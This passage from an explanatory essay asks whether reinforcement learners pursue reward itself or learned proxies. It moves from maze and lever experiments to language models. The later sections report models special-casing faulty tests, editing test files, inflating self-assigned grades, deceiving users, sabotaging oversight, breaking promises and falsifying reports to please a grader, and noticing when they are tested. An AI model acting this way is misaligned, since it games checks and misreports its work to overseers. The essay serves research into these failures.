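If the robot's reward program rewarded deliveries to any lit house, an agent that pursued reward itself would go to lit houses, and so would an agent that had internalised the lights as its goal. The two would behave differently only once those deliveries stopped producing reward, because the first agent would then look for another source of reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the hypothesis that agents learn to pursue reward itself, which is a rival to Udell's.

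### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a narrower definition for language models. Under that definition, the model must represent its grader and act on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

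Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the agent more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Just before each press, the agent's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its own movements, so Turner expects the update to strengthen its responses to those things. Rewards could strengthen a tendency to act for the sake of the button press only if that tendency was already active before some of them, and he sees no reason why an early learner would have it. If the room had blue walls, blueness would also accompany every reward, but nobody expects the agent to make blueness its goal.

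The agent may later work out that the button causes the updates. Turner argues that this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button, because its decisions still come from its responses to rubbish. A capable agent could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up, and avoid pressing it for that reason.

He then answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume much more thorough exploration than a real agent could survive. Suppose an agent chooses between tidying up and pressing the button, and presses the button with probability p. With a learning rate of 1, the average update to the total that controls this choice is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. If pressing the button gives 100 more reward than tidying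 up, but the agent presses it only once in a million choices, the average update is 0.0001. If the agent is instead equally likely to choose either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average update is 0.25.

The second argument is that training selects for agents that get reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always coincides with reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that go to red objects.

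He does expect generally intelligent agents to care about reward as a secondary matter. He also concedes that a broad range of tasks might favour this motive, since every task could strengthen a response to reward, while only one strengthens a response to rubbish.

In November 2022, Turner withdrew the post's statement that policy-gradient updates reinforce the computations that preceded the reward, because it is not true in general. The post now describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023, he added that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which train a policy directly, without a model that predicts the effects of actions.

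The first change weakens the argument more than it may seem to, because the policy-gradient rule can strengthen a feature whose weight is zero, as the example of the corner and the cheese showed. The network must already compute the feature, but the feature doesn't need to have influenced any earlier choice.

### Two levers

In an invented game, an agent gets ten pulls per episode on two levers that look the same in every episode. One lever, picked at random each episode, pays 1 on every pull, and the other pays nothing. If the agent always pulls the left lever, it earns 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, an average of 5. If it watches the payments and switches levers when the first pull pays nothing, it earns an average of 0.5 on the first pull and 1 on each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.5.

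A policy-gradient method can learn to do this. Let x be +1 when the previous pull showed that the right lever gives reward, and −1 when it showed that the left one does. The agent pulls the right lever with probability σ(wx), and w starts at zero. With the same learning rate and baseline as in the example of the corner and the cheese, the first update again raises w by 0.25, whichever lever the agent pulls. A weight that favours the right lever regardless of x rises in half the episodes and falls in the other half, so it doesn't grow on average. The agent therefore comes to track reward without having acted on it before. But it has to remember its last pull and whether that pull was rewarded, and combine them into x.

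Over n pulls, a learner that watches the rewards earns (n − 1)/2 more than one that makes a fixed choice, so it has no advantage if the episode ends after one pull. The same was true in the coin game and the cheese mazes, where reaching the reward ended the episode.

A visible cue also reduces the advantage. Suppose a light marks one of the levers and is right in a certain share of episodes.

| Share of episodes where the light is right | Follows the light | Watches payments only | Tries the light first, then watches payments |
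|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 98% | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.98 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 0%, after training | 0.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

When the light is right 98% of the time, a learner that always follows it earns more than one that ignores it and tracks the reward. Combining the two strategies earns only 1.8% more than following the light alone. When the light is always right, training gives the learner no reason to track the reward, although doing so would be worth 9 out of 10 if the light later became misleading.

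### Agents that learn within an episode

Experiments with real networks have used many versions of this game. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) introduced *RL²*, a method in which a network with memory receives its past actions and rewards as inputs. The network keeps its memory across several episodes of the same task and loses it when the task changes. Duan and colleagues argue that if different tasks need different strategies, the agent must work out which task it is in, and past rewards help it do so. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that training on the total reward over several episodes favours fast exploration, because what the agent learns in early episodes can increase its reward in later ones.

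In one test, the agent had 100 pulls on ten levers, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward. It earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore have represented a better way of using the rewards, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

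*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the closest experiment to the two-lever game. One lever gave a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. After training, the experimenters fixed the network's weights, and it still adapted to each new pair of levers. Networks trained without the last reward as an input performed no better than chance, even with the easiest pairs.

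Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that a recurrent agent's memory holds a belief about which task it faces, and their experiments support this. The agent's rewards are evidence about the task. For example, if the better of two levers gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, one reward from the left lever raises the probability that it is the better one from 50% to 75%. A second reward raises it to 90%, and a failure after that lowers it to 75%.

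The trained agents of Wang and colleagues also gave up immediate reward to get such evidence. In one game, nine levers gave a reward of 1 and a tenth gave 5. An eleventh gave at most 1, and the amount indicated which lever gave 5. Over five pulls, picking one of the first ten levers at random and staying with it earns 7 on average, and trying them in turn until one gives 5, then staying with that one, earns an average of 11. The agent pulled the eleventh lever once and then the best lever four times, which earns 20.55 on average.

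In another experiment the agent saw two unfamiliar pictures, one worth 1 and the other −1, which swapped sides at random over ten trials. A well-trained agent guessed on the first trial, then always picked the rewarded picture. This behaviour can't come from a fixed preference for some picture, since the agent had never seen the test pictures before. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached top performance.

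These results show that a model-free policy gradient can produce an agent that changes its behaviour as soon as the rewards change, but not that the agent is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The task is to pull the rewarded lever, so the agent never has to choose between the task and the reward.

The tests also don't show whether the agent tracks reward itself or the input that reports the payment. The agent's weights are fixed during the tests, and it responds to that input. The input accompanied reward throughout training, so it could itself be a proxy, though an unusually reliable one. An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by continuing to train the network while the input reported a payment of 1 for the lever that paid nothing. An agent that relied on the report would at first keep pulling that lever.

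The same difficulty arises in a much larger system, AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained AdA on a space of more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks in a three-dimensional world. The agent earned reward only when a stated condition held, such as two objects being close together, and it often had to experiment to find out which objects combined to make new ones. It received its previous reward as an input and kept its memory across repeated attempts at a task. It adapted to new, hand-designed tasks about as quickly as human players, without further training.

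No network could store a separate habit for each of 10⁴⁰ tasks, so AdA must use information from the current attempt. But it received a description of the goal in every task, and an agent that pursued the described goal and used reward only to check its progress would behave much like one that pursued reward. Memory also mattered, since two designs that could retrieve stored experience adapted in this world and an ordinary recurrent network did not.

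The agent that followed a misleading partner between coloured spheres could see the penalties, so observing reward is not enough to make an agent track it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it repeated a wrong route even after the partner had gone. It had trained only with near-perfect partners, so, like an agent whose light is always right, it had little need to check the rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeats the original experimenters' suggestion of training with a wider range of partners, which would make checking the rewards worthwhile.

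### Planners and visible buttons

Turner restricts his argument to model-free methods, which leaves out agents that plan by predicting the reward of each option. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent that can foresee how a reward would change its motives must already have a predictive model. The agent could also use that model to predict reward, and would then choose the option with the highest predicted reward. Turner replied that the agent could also foresee being drawn into a bad habit and avoid it, though he was not sure when this would outweigh the attraction of the reward.

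The boundary between the two kinds of agent is also unclear. Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a network on a task with two actions and two rooms. Each action usually led to its own room but sometimes to the other. One room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the first action unexpectedly leads to the second room, and the agent is rewarded. An agent acting out of simple habit would repeat the first action, while a planner would switch to the second, which leads to that room more reliably. The network behaved like the planner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern has other explanations, but the planning found in the Sokoban agent also came from model-free training.

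A planner's behaviour depends on how it predicts reward. Suppose the tidying agent can see the button, and its reward model gives 0.9 of the credit for each past reward to rubbish in the bin and 0.1 to the button going down. Tidying up takes ten minutes and has a predicted reward of 1. If the agent can press the button itself once a second, 600 presses in those ten minutes have a predicted reward of 60. The planner will therefore try the button, even though most of the credit went to the rubbish. Further learning will strengthen the prediction if the presses bring real rewards, or remove the button's credit if they bring none. A planner whose model gives the button no credit would predict no reward from pressing it and carry on tidying.

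Steven Byrnes argues that agents trained by temporal-difference learning tend to "want" noticeable things in the world that came just before reward. If pressing a big red button on the wall triggers the reward, and the agent can see the button, he expects the button to get much of the credit. The agent will then probably want somebody to press it, and may try to take control of it. Byrnes doesn't expect the agent to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it knows the wire is there, because its critic has never assigned any value to a short circuit. If the agent tried the wire once and received a reward, its critic would update and the agent would want to do it again, as with an addictive drug.

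Byrnes and Turner agree that the learner usually pursues something in the world, but which thing it pursues matters a great deal for safety. An agent that wants rubbish in the bin does its job, whereas one that wants the button pressed could neglect the rubbish. One reader objected that Byrnes's outcome depends on the agent having just the right level of understanding. A very simple agent might be content to watch a video of the button, and a slightly more capable one might trace the cause of its rewards to the wire. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon find that the video brings no reward. As for the wire, he argued that understanding more does not by itself change the critic's existing values.

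### Whether varied training favours reward

Paul Christiano objected more generally to *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor choosing actions this way over time. Byrnes replied that an agent may settle on the task as its goal before it meets cases where reward and task completion differ. Christiano thought this would require reward to match task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an agent that learns from human ratings. It can almost always earn slightly higher ratings by working out what the person will rate highly, even when that is not quite the best way to do the task.

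A small difference in reward can take a long time to change a learner's policy. If modelling the rater earns 1% more in every episode, the average loss from not modelling the rater is the same as in the first row of the stagewise-learning example. That row implied about 248,000 episodes before a switch between two policies for a small grid. A policy that models a human rater could be far more complex than one that does the task, which would delay the switch. Byrnes also pointed out that other influences on training, such as a penalty on complex solutions, can favour the policy that earns slightly less.

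Thane Ruthenis argued in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that varied training environments would overcome such obstacles. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent that uses all its abilities to pursue one fixed goal. Ruthenis accepts that shard theory describes a real stage of development, but thinks that if the environments are varied enough, any fixed proxy or combination of proxies will diverge from the rewarded goal in at least one of them. Each time this happens, the update moves the agent towards the rewarded goal itself. Motives that draw effort away from that goal also reduce reward in some environments, so training should weaken them. He expects real training to stop short of producing a wrapper-mind, as he thinks it did in humans.

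A critic replied that the argument risks being circular, because if an agent trained in many environments still pursues a proxy, Ruthenis can always answer that the environments weren't varied enough. The critic added that each new environment may only improve the agent's knowledge of what earns reward. An agent with some other goal could use this knowledge to score well in training while keeping its goal. It might also stop exploring, or avoid the situations that would correct it.

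Ruthenis then argued more specifically from variety that if the environments are too many and too complex for the agent to store a habit for each, it needs some way of producing new habits as it goes. He expects training to shape this mechanism to serve the rewarded goal, at least approximately. The critic agreed that a capable agent needs such a mechanism, but saw no reason why the mechanism should control the agent's motives. The agent could use it to make new habits that serve whatever it already pursues.

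The two-lever game supports Ruthenis on one point, since every fixed choice fails there and training does produce a policy that responds to reward. Training has this result because the game removes every other cue and shows the agent each reward. Variety alone has a weaker effect. If a light always marked the right lever, the agent would have no reason to check the rewards, however many kinds of lever the game had.

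The rewarded goal is also different from the reward signal. If training made every proxy for a correct delivery unreliable, a robot could learn to pursue correct deliveries rather than the reward signal. To separate the two, training would have to include errors in the reward, such as rewarding the robot for leaving parcels at the wrong house.

### An internal model of reward

A learner can also keep its own model of the reward and continue learning from that model when the real reward stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built such an agent to study how children keep the values their caregivers taught them. In a five-by-five grid, a simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, but training continued.

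An ordinary PPO agent quickly stopped going to the square. A route with four steps forward earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver was there but lost 0.18 once the caregiver was gone, so each update then made the agent less likely to take it. Most of the agents in earlier sections kept their proxies partly because training had stopped before the test.

The second agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. Once the caregiver had left, this network supplied the social part of the reward. If P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, the agent trained on

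U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the prediction. This agent reached the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal model also helped the agent learn in unfamiliar grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, then let them continue with five, using only the internal reward. These agents did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and did not differ significantly from agents that still received the real reward. Predicting the reward for one action may generalise more easily than choosing a whole sequence of actions. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached a goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver left.

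When the experimenters trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, it made errors that the agent learned to exploit. After the caregiver left, the internal reward rose while the agent reached fewer green squares. In one example, the agent moved in a loop and never reached the square.

Even a small error in predicted reward can mislead the agent. Suppose a typical route takes four steps forward and one turn, and a new green square appears as soon as the agent reaches the previous one. Going to the squares then earns a net 0.22 every five steps, or 0.044 per step. Turning on the spot costs nothing, so if the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.05 for each turn, an eighth of the reward for a square, spinning has a higher predicted return than going to the squares.

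This agent very closely tracks its model of reward, which is a proxy for what the caregiver would reward. Features that could mislead a policy can also mislead the model. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver praised the agent for moving the boulder, a simple learner would take moving boulders to be the goal. But more experience with the caregiver improves the model, and each doubling of the number of rewards cut its prediction error about tenfold.

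### What favours proxies and what favours tracking reward

Several of these conditions can occur together and work in opposite directions, as they did for the agent that followed its partner.

| Condition | Favours proxies | Favours tracking reward |
|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | stays the same from task to task | changes, and only the rewards reveal how |
| What the agent observes | no rewards, or one at the very end | repeated rewards, with a memory of them |
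| Other cues | almost always right in training | often wrong |
| Ways to get reward without doing the task | the agent never tries them | the agent finds them during training |
| How the agent chooses | by habit | by plans, using a model of what causes reward |

Udell's hypothesis combines a complicated condition for reward with a changing mix of tasks. The changing mix could favour tracking reward if the tasks reward different things and the agent can observe the results. The complicated condition works against tracking reward because it makes each result less informative.

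In the two-lever game, the agent can tell from one failure that it has the wrong lever. Suppose instead that the delivery robot has to find out which of two doors is the right one. Even at the right door, it earns reward only if the other three conditions also hold, which happens in 2.7% of attempts. After one failure at the first door, the chance that this is the right door falls from 50% to 49.3%. After ten failures it is still 43%, and it takes 81 to bring it below 10%. One success would settle the question, but successes are rare. A visible cue, such as a name on the door, is much more useful to the robot than its own record of rewards.

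A robot that can check the other three conditions can rule out the door after just one delivery that earns nothing while all three hold. The gate's complexity therefore hinders reward-tracking mainly in learners that cannot represent its conditions, which are the simple learners Udell had in mind.

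## Proxies and reward-seeking in language models trained by reinforcement

Large language models are not simple learners in Udell's sense. They first learn to predict text, and then receive rewards for their answers. On programming tasks, the reward usually depends on automated tests, and a program may have to meet every condition the tests check to earn it. On other tasks, a grader, often another language model, scores the answer. But before its first reward, the model has already been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning.

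A language model can represent far more candidate proxies than a maze agent can, including the reward process itself. This weakens part of Turner's 2022 case against expecting reward-seeking, which relied on early learners having no tendency to act to get reward. He no longer applies that argument to language models, because a model that already has the concept of reward may sometimes act on it, and training could then strengthen the tendency. He also thinks a model could learn from its training text that clever AI systems try to get reward, and come to behave that way.

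### Why a model might pass a faulty test

One problem in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) requires a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a faulty test accepts only 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails the test. A model can pass it by adding a special case that returns 20 for those inputs.

The special case exploits a faulty reward, which people usually call reward hacking. The term describes the model's behavior, which several motives could produce. The model may aim to pass tests, a proxy that coincided with correct code in most of its training. It may have a narrow habit of adding special cases because similar code earned reward before. Or it may value the reward signal itself and pass the test to get it. The table shows how a model with each motive might behave in three invented situations.

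| Situation | Pursues passing tests | Adds special cases by habit | Values the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test contains an error | adds a special case | adds a special case | adds a special case |
| The model learns that the grader ignores the tests and scores only coding style | still passes the tests | still adds a special case | writes in the preferred style |
| The model can write a high score into the reward record | leaves the record alone | leaves the record alone | changes the record |

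A model that pursues the grader's approval would also switch to the preferred style, but it might leave the record alone.

Experimenters can measure exploitation without knowing why a model does it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a response counts as a hack if it earns reward while a loophole exists but fails once the experimenters remove the loophole. One small model, trained on mathematics problems with hints in the prompt, learned to copy the hint and failed when the hint was missing or wrong. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or manipulate the program that checks it, and the experimenters score the two outcomes separately. They found that models can learn to hack from supervised examples even when only 1% of the examples contain hacking, so a model may already hack when reinforcement begins.

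### Does reward hacking show that models value reward?

Turner argues that it does not. He says that in nearly all known cases, models find unintended solutions, such as the special case above, and leave the reward signal alone. He points to an Anthropic experiment that gradually led the model Claude towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, about 0.02%.

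He has also said he would be proved wrong if a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning both tried to influence its reward signal and, across varied tasks, chose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time. He still predicts that this will not happen spontaneously, though he considers it more likely than he did in 2022.

Some readers replied that the distinction matters little in practice. If a model does whatever would make an intact reward function return a high score, it behaves like one that values the score, except when it can overwrite the score. One reader thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pursues "solving the task" in a sense that includes tampering with test code, which is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another described a model that had to make a function run faster and instead changed the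 timer so that it always reported zero. Whether this counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or one of its inputs.

This is a good reply to anyone who finds Turner's distinction reassuring, because a model that pursues passing tests can do much of the same damage as one that values the reward signal. The distinction still matters for Udell's hypothesis, because the first model has internalised a proxy, while the second would support the rival account. The low rate of tampering is also limited evidence, since a model that almost never tampers has had little chance to learn that tampering increases reward.

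Turner acknowledges that a model could choose actions because they bring reward without ever tampering with anything, and that he knew of no experiment that tested for this.

### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study models that can set their own reward. They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task, and they prove that wireheading is the best policy under a certain condition.

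Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. In every state, the agent can take a manipulating action that earns 1, while any action that only works on the task earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. If the agent manipulates at every step, it earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total. If it takes one task action and then acts optimally, it earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore better by at least

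1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

If honest work earns at most 0.9 on average, the advantage is at least 0.1. The result describes the optimal policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. But when the model grades itself, that policy is easy to find, because the model only has to write a high number.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the Selfgrade condition, the model answered, graded its answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In the Honest condition, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The Control condition used the external measure and no self-grading.

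When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. In the Selfgrade condition, grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Models were also overconfident about summaries in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. Grade inflation there was still about 0.55 for summaries, but near zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic.

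Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, but the difference between tasks may have a simpler explanation. A grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95, while one that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate them by only 0.20. The models may have given themselves nearly full marks on both tasks. ROUGE, the measure of accuracy for summaries, counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low.

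The experiment shows that a model trained on a reward it can set will learn to exploit it. It doesn't show that the models came to value reward, because the policy-gradient rule makes high grades more likely in the same way as any other rewarded output. The quality of the answer had no direct effect on the reward, so the models had little incentive to improve it. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to inflate its grades without abandoning the task.

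### Learning to hack from correct answers

Models can also learn to hack when every answer they are trained on is honest. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini attempted programming problems that each had one wrong test. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases. The model hacked in 28% of its answers. The experimenters discarded these and checked the rest with a language model and by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.

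They then trained the model on these solutions, including its written reasoning, but removed the instruction that encouraged hacking. The model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they left the instruction in place during training, hacking decreased.

The difference probably comes from the reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Trained with the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing tests without being told to. Udell's crude rule of credit assignment would have a similar effect, because thoughts about passing tests came before many of the reinforced answers, even though the answers did not depend on those thoughts.

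The same solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But for every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Honest answers therefore still discourage hacking, and the net effect depends on how often the model already hacked.

The experimenters used supervised fine-tuning, so the model imitated selected answers and received no reward. They did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. One reader pointed out that an update favours whatever makes the same text easiest to produce, which may not be the computation that originally produced it. Turner, who mentored the project and had suggested that correct labels might not be enough, counts the result as support for his view of reward. The experimenters say this mechanism is almost certainly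 not why leading models hack today.

### How far hacking spreads

Language models rewarded for exploiting tests can also misbehave on other tasks, which suggests that they learn more than a narrow habit. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared a version of o3-mini trained to reward-hack with a baseline. During reinforcement learning, the hacking model increasingly deceived users about its tools and sabotaged oversight, and it did both more than the baseline. It did not, however, invent more facts. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that also found wider misbehaviour after a model was rewarded for hacking. They add that telling a model during training that it may misbehave can partly prevent the spread, by reducing the conflict between what the instructions allow and what earns reward.

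*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same protection by changing a model's beliefs. The experimenters trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with wrong tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before any of them ran. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour.

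Hacking also depends on the kind of task. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training that rewarded hacking raised the hack rate of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, from 3% to 38% on programming problems with impossible tests. Versions of the model previously trained to have a particular character also learned to hack on programming problems, even when questions about their principles made up a quarter of each training step. But on written tasks unlike the training problems, these versions hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

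That pattern fits Udell's account, in which reward strengthens a response mainly in the contexts where it was rewarded. The spread to deception and sabotage is harder to explain as separate habits, but it does not necessarily mean that the models value reward. Training may instead have changed the kind of character the model plays. *Persona Features* found that GPT-4o models trained to hack had higher activity in one of the internal features it studied.

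### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test for the kind of reward-seeking that Turner said lacked evidence. They change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measure whether its behaviour changes to match.

Suppose the choice is between two equivalent ways of writing a list in Python, a loop and a compact form called a comprehension. The experimenters train one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The documents describe only preferences and never show a model acting on them. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measured gap is

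R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the conflicting one. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. Describing two conflicting preferences removes that ambiguity.

The researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in almost every comparison, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

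They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. The model's preference for the grader over each of the other parties, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew during training. Its preferences among the other parties, which included a fictional European law, changed much less.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. To get access to a system, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

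| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it) were 0.87/0.13 = 6.7 under one belief and 0.09/0.91 = 0.099 under the other. The difference was similarly large on a second test, where the checkpoint could falsify reports to a regulator.

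The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint. In the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewards completion left the rate of promise-breaking close to where it had started. The late checkpoint therefore already tended to break promises before training on these documents, and the training showed how much that tendency depended on what the model believed about the grader.

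Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. When the models chose between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so that habit would not explain the change in style. Training seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to do what the grader rewards, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

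The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The models did not always recall the documents, and training on the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs. Later checkpoints might also learn better from documents, though the experimenters examined this and several other explanations and found that none was sufficient to explain the results.

These results match the invented case in which the grader scores only style, and a fixed attachment to passing tests doesn't easily explain them. They don't show that the models would alter the reward record, so they don't meet Turner's criteria. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

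### What a model's stated reasoning shows

Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied these steps during the same o3 training. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned explicitly about reward and searched for a grader's files more often. Successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very low, so an increase in hacking does not explain the growth in this reasoning.

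Turner points out that a model that writes something like "this will get a higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how its training text describes AI systems. It may also want reward in order to achieve something else, or value reward for its own sake. This is harder to judge for the o3 checkpoints, which used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight, and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical response, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

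*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems. The most common reason that agents in an OpenAI evaluation gave for joining an attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is evidence that they were aiming at the score, but a model could do that because it is trying to pass the task, get the grader's approval or get reward itself.

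A model's failure to mention the grader is weak evidence that it is ignoring the grader. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

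Later safety training can remove this reasoning from a model's output while leaving it unclear whether the motive has changed. On the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model was behaving well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

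A model's stated reasoning can suggest a motive, which researchers can test by changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing models' beliefs. They also cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Even these tests can mislead if the model recognises them. In one transcript, a model sided with users, saying that graders would reward this.

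### Which motives training selects

Training selects among motives only through the behaviour they produce. Suppose that 2% of a model's tasks have faulty tests, and that another 10% have no tests and a grader scores a written explanation instead. A model that always does what the user wants fails the faulty tests and earns 98% of the possible reward. A model that only tries to pass tests earns full reward on 90% of tasks and, say, half on the explanations, or 95% in total. A reward-seeker that understands each grader earns 100%.

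But a model with two separate habits, passing tests in code and pleasing the grader in explanations, also earns 100%, so the reward alone doesn't show whether a model learned these proxies or the single motive of seeking reward. A new kind of grader might reveal the difference, because a reward-seeker can work out what the grader scores, whereas the other model needs time to learn a third habit. This is one reason to expect longer and more varied training to favour reward-seeking in models that can already reason about graders, as it may have done in o3.

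Even then, several motives would do equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that cares only about the discounted reward following its current action, and another that wants developers to select it for deployment, even if this means giving up reward. It classes a rote habit of special-casing wrong tests separately, as reward hacking, because that habit poses a different danger.

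Training on situations where the proxy and the goal differ worked in the coin game and the mazes, but it may not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeker does whatever it expects to be rewarded, so if it understands the grader, its regret is zero on every training task. When it misjudges the grader, the lost reward may correct its beliefs without changing its motive. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training could fail this way, by teaching a model what graders reward without changing what it pursues.

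Selection by reward may also not fully determine a model's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection account leaves out reflection. A model that deliberates about its own motives could change them in ways that its training rewards never favoured.
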